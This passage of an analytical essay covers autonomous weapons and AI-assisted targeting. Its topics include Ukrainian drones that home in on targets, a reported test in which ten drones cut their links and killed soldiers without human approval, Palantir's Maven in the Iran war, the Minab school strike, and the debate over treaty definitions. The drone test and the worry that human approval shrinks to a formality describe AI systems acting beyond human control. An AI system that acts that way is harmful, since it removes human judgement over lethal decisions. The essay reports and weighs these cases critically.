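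Jamming is also a reason to build drones that can find their own targets, because only those drones are still useful when the signal fails before the pilot has found a target. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that weapons without a radio link resist jamming and hijacking and are harder to detect.

Software already finds some targets. A speaker quoted in Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") said enthusiastically that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see, and mark it with a small square. If the pilot merely accepts the marked target, this is the arrangement that Noel Sharkey put at level 3 of his scale and called unacceptable.

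By autumn 2026 the use of such drones was growing. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and whether dummy targets can fool the software instead. Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* reports a Russian loitering munition with AI-guided optics, first seen in strikes on Sumy in February 2025. The evidence doesn't establish the headline's claim that the drone hunts without human control, since advanced autonomy could mean homing in on a target that a person had chosen.

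Terminology is also inconsistent in Ukraine, where the military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An official who announces autonomous drones may therefore mean ordinary remotely piloted ones.

### "Terminator mode"

The most direct claim about a fully autonomous attack became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier without anyone approving the targets. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled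 Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This is better evidence than anything from Libya, because a man who claims to know about the attack says plainly that the drones chose the targets. But it is only his account, and he builds such drones, wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on them and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The later inspection could show that people had died, but not how the drones had chosen them.

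Mako calls the ten drones a small swarm, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the drones coordinated or just flew out together. There is much less public evidence about coordinated drone groups in this war than about automatic homing.

People apparently still decided where the drones would attack. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did something similar outside the war, choosing and bombing a target using a map that a person had drawn. Both count as autonomous weapons under ICRAC's definition because nobody chose the particular target. Drawing the area is a real decision, and Nasu would give it considerable weight, but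 an order to destroy everything inside it leaves no room to spare a soldier who is surrendering.

The test was a one-off, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and Ukraine's rules still forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step.

### Bolton's "not yet widely deployed"

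ICRAC itself has published little about the war in Ukraine. Its 2024 and 2025 statements name Gaza but never Ukraine. Altmann and Sauer's work on stability came out years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), published about a year before the invasion, Sauer argued that the strategic and ethical risks of such weapons outweigh their military benefits.

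Stop Killer Robots, an ally of ICRAC, has been more direct. Its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), delivered on 12 May 2025, referred to reported weapons "with concerning levels of autonomy" in both Gaza and Ukraine. The next day, ICRAC member Matthew Bolton told the same consultations, in his *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA* (2025), that autonomous weapons "have not yet been widely deployed", so few people might count as their victims. He argued that a treaty should provide help for victims before there are many.

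The two remarks are compatible, because a drone that homes in on a target its pilot chose can have a worrying degree of autonomy without being an autonomous weapon. Bolton must have meant newer weapons, though, because landmines meet the Red Cross definition that ICRAC uses and have many victims. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, newer autonomous weapons had also killed at least two people by the time Bolton spoke.

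## The case for these systems, and where the two sides part

Armies that use AI to find targets stress that a person still decides. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets can refuse all of them, and has the same legal duties as when analysts drew up the list by hand. Defenders add that the officer has better evidence, because software can go through far more of it than analysts can. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that commanders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

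The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to 2017, when Project Maven used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance, and click on one to get a proposed unit, weapon and line of attack. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The combined map might also protect civilians if it shows, for example, that there is a clinic next to a missile launcher.

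### Heller's test

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, defends such technology by arguing that human soldiers also make mistakes. His 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* was about autonomous weapons. ICRAC's vice-chair Elke Schwarz and her co-author Neil Renic replied to it in 2024, as did the legal scholar Marta Bo. Heller then answered all three in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

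Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if the state that wants to use it shows that it complies with the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers do. He thinks these weapons may meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, if ever, in close fighting in dense cities. He says he will happily join the campaign against them if they never meet it anywhere.

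Heller thinks soldiers are a low standard for machines to meet. They are tired, frightened and angry, and psychologists have had little success in training people out of their biases under such conditions. A machine can practise in more situations than a soldier, who has to eat and sleep, and its training does not need to reproduce the fear of death. Heller also thinks that much of the law is simpler than critics suggest. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever he may be thinking, so recognising surrender largely means recognising objects. Heller accepts that other cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

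Schwarz and Renic object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They traced two of his accuracy figures to companies that sell the products. The 94.78% figure for object recognition came from material by Malong Technologies. The "nearly 95%" figure came from a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels, without the camouflage and gunfire of a battlefield.

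Even if software really were 95% accurate, most of the people it flagged as fighters could be civilians. Suppose one person in a hundred in a city is a fighter, and the software classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so about five in six of the people flagged would be civilians. A soldier with the same accuracy would do just as badly if he judged everybody in the city, but soldiers mostly judge people they already have reason to suspect. The problem is therefore worst for software that scores a whole population, as Lavender reportedly does in Gaza.

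Heller agrees that company claims need "a large grain of salt", but he points out that soldiers also train in unrepresentative conditions and that nobody can test them for every battle. He expects armies to improve their machines much faster than their soldiers. That seems likely, and Schwarz and Renic themselves expected better data and hardware to solve some of the problems they listed in 2024. But future improvements don't help an army decide whether a tool is good enough now. For that, it needs measurements from conditions like those of the war it is fighting.

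Measurement could not settle part of the disagreement. Heller cites soldiers who fire into an area without knowing who is there as a precedent for weapons that attack whatever fits a profile. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill someone. Heller asks why this understanding should make war less violent, and what the moral objection is to a machine whose errors kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic had given no direct answer, because their objection concerns who may take a life as well as how many people die.

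Heller says much less about target lists. He accepts that Israel's reliance on Lavender and the Gospel is a significant cause for concern. Bo fears that such software hampers people's judgement, but Heller replies that a tool which helps soldiers pick lawful targets more accurately would "enable" that judgement. He regards whether a particular tool does so as an empirical question.

A tool with a lower error rate may still cause more mistakes in total, because its speed also leads to more attacks. An army that makes 100 strikes and gets 10% of them wrong makes 10 mistakes, while one that makes 1,000 strikes and gets 5% wrong makes 50. Since Heller wants as few civilian deaths as possible, he should care about the total as well as the rate. Defenders can answer that more strikes may shorten a war. American officials made a related claim, that fast targeting kept Iran from rebuilding its forces.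 ICRAC doubts that faster targeting wins wars, and neither side has shown much evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Klare reports that more than 170 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school long before the strike.

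Four days after the strike, Peter Asaro, ICRAC's chair, discussed it with AFP on the sidelines of UN talks in Geneva. He was not delivering an ICRAC statement, and AFP's article, carried by Malay Mail, identified him as vice-chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. He thought the United States and Israel had probably used AI to find targets in Iran, because they had hit so many after what looked like very little planning. He did not claim that AI had caused the deaths in Minab. He asked how old the data were, if AI was involved, and whether this was a "database error". He also suggested that the weapon might have fallen short of a correctly chosen target. He was most worried by the possibility that a system had classified the school as a threat.

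Old data soon became the leading explanation for the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. The base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers also check. If anyone had recorded the school, the building would have come off the list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer had little reason to notice these changes without comparing older images. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

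If this account is right, it helps the defenders' case, because the evidence was there and software is good at finding such evidence. Computer vision, for example, can compare two satellite images pixel by pixel. But Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for that check, and software that takes its targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's mistakes. The account also weakens one of Asaro's inferences, because an army that has spent decades compiling a target list can hit a great many targets on the first day without AI. Officials have since confirmed, however, that Maven helped identify priority targets in Iran.

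The reports do not agree on how the school came to be attacked. As Klare describes the Central Command assessment, the site was put on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Yet he also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts could be consistent if analysts left an old entry in the database, software copied it into a ranked list and an officer approved the list, but that is only a guess. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and by then press reports citing US officials blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence.

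These officials may all have their own reasons for the explanations they give, since blaming a few analysts protects an expensive programme and blaming the software protects the commanders who decided how to use it. Outsiders cannot check either account, which supports Asaro's complaint that there is no easy way to find out what went wrong with a secret system. Even a supplier may not know how its product was used. Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

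Whoever approved the Minab strike apparently did not know that the building was a school. On present evidence, the strike is a poor argument against AI in particular, because not knowing this would have been just as bad if the target list had been on paper. It better supports ICRAC's condition that people be fully aware of the target area at the time of an attack.

### Reviewing 13,000 targets

The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Spending an hour checking each target would take 43 people working eight-hour days. The United States has thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, so the total does not by itself show that review was a formality.

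It does not show that review was careful either. At the 80 approvals an hour that Bloomberg had reported for Maven, one officer could sign off on all 13,000 in about 163 hours, or four working weeks. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look over a planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but it is not publicly known how long they spend on each one in Iran or how many proposals they turned down.

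Time pressure also differs between kinds of target. Analysts can study a headquarters for years before a war, whereas a mobile launcher that Maven finds at noon may have moved by one o'clock. Both the case for speed and the worry about hasty approval are much stronger for the launcher. The school in Minab apparently belonged to the slower category and was still approved as a target. Extra time helps only if someone is responsible for checking that old target entries are still accurate.

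Experiments can partly show how people behave when they do check, and ICRAC's Noel Sharkey relies on one such study, involving Tomahawk missiles. Heller accepts that a vast amount of research supports the existence of automation bias. But he argues that this bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that people also undertrust machines and ignore good advice. He concludes that humans should be in the loop only if autonomous weapons can't be trusted.

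An officer who wrongly trusts a proposed target may kill civilians, while one who wrongly rejects it spares a lawful target that no law of war requires him to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful, and a reviewer rejects half of the unlawful ones and a tenth of the lawful ones. The review prevents 50 unlawful strikes and 90 lawful ones. If the software improves until 990 of the targets are lawful, the same reviewer prevents 5 unlawful strikes and 99 lawful ones.

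Heller would presumably remove the human reviewer at that point, while ICRAC would keep him. If the reviewer rejects a lawful target such as a missile launcher, it may hit a town the next day. A reviewer who undertrusts the software can also kill civilians directly by overriding its advice to hold fire, for example when it has detected a school.

Armies could measure some of this themselves by slipping known civilian buildings into the lists their officers review, with a safeguard to stop any strike. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images. If officers rejected nearly all of the civilian buildings, that would be good evidence that human approval still works as a check at the pace of a modern war. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, the retired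 general who was Project Maven's founding director, also sees a risk that people will rely too heavily on machines and cut short their own review.

### Should a weapons treaty cover target lists?

People behave differently under different armies' rules, so it matters a lot which rules exist. In its May 2024 submission, ICRAC asked for a treaty on systems that "generate or select targets". Because of the "or", the treaty would cover software that only produces a list of targets.

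Governments have chosen a narrower definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, refers to weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) expresses concern that the word "identify" could exclude some weapons. For example, a government might argue that a drone does not identify anything if its operator has told it what kind of vehicle to look for.

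On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components operating together. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of killing someone in the process, without intervention from its operator. The Gospel and Lavender identify targets and arguably select them, but a person orders the bombing, so on the ordinary reading they fall outside this definition. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the July draft workable and warned against narrowing it.

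Some targeting software could still fall under the definition. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. The group's chair said that the two wordings mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one hour to the next. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, could include a component merely because it can contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to give it the same legal review as a weapon.

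The word "capable" could matter a great deal for Maven. Schwarz and Renic think programs like it could operate fully autonomously, though a person currently approves the targets. If an army could remove that approval by changing a setting, the network would arguably be capable of attacking without intervention even while officers still approved every strike. Governments that use such networks would probably resist this reading.

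It is also unclear what counts as intervention, since an officer who clicks "accept" every 45 seconds has intervened in some sense. ICRAC might get much of what it wants without the word "generate" if a treaty counted approval as intervention only when it met ICRAC's conditions for human control. Software linked to a weapon through an officer who approves everything would then count as part of an autonomous weapon, while a list that analysts really check would not.

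That would be easier to apply than a treaty on everything that helps to generate targets. Armies use software to translate messages, draw maps and sort photographs, and all of it can influence whom they attack. A very broad treaty would also give more governments a reason to stay out. But a treaty with no standard for approval would let a government avoid the rules just by having a person press a button to approve.

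The expert group already has some of the ideas it would need. ICRAC welcomed an earlier draft that required a human to assess legal and ethical considerations when using autonomous weapons. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), speakers on 2 September asked for measures against automation bias, and Mexico wanted tests under conditions as unpredictable as real combat. Similar measures would make sense for target lists, whether in this treaty or in separate rules on military AI.

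### Two more years of talks

The September agreement did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries supported the agreed report, though Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the final report for not fully reflecting the group's progress, but calls it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had taken a similar view of the group's draft.

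Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

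Diplomats at UN talks settled for two years of work on rules that may or may not be binding. The Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRAC would rather negotiate in the General Assembly, where a majority could start work on a treaty over American and Russian objections, though neither country would have to join it.
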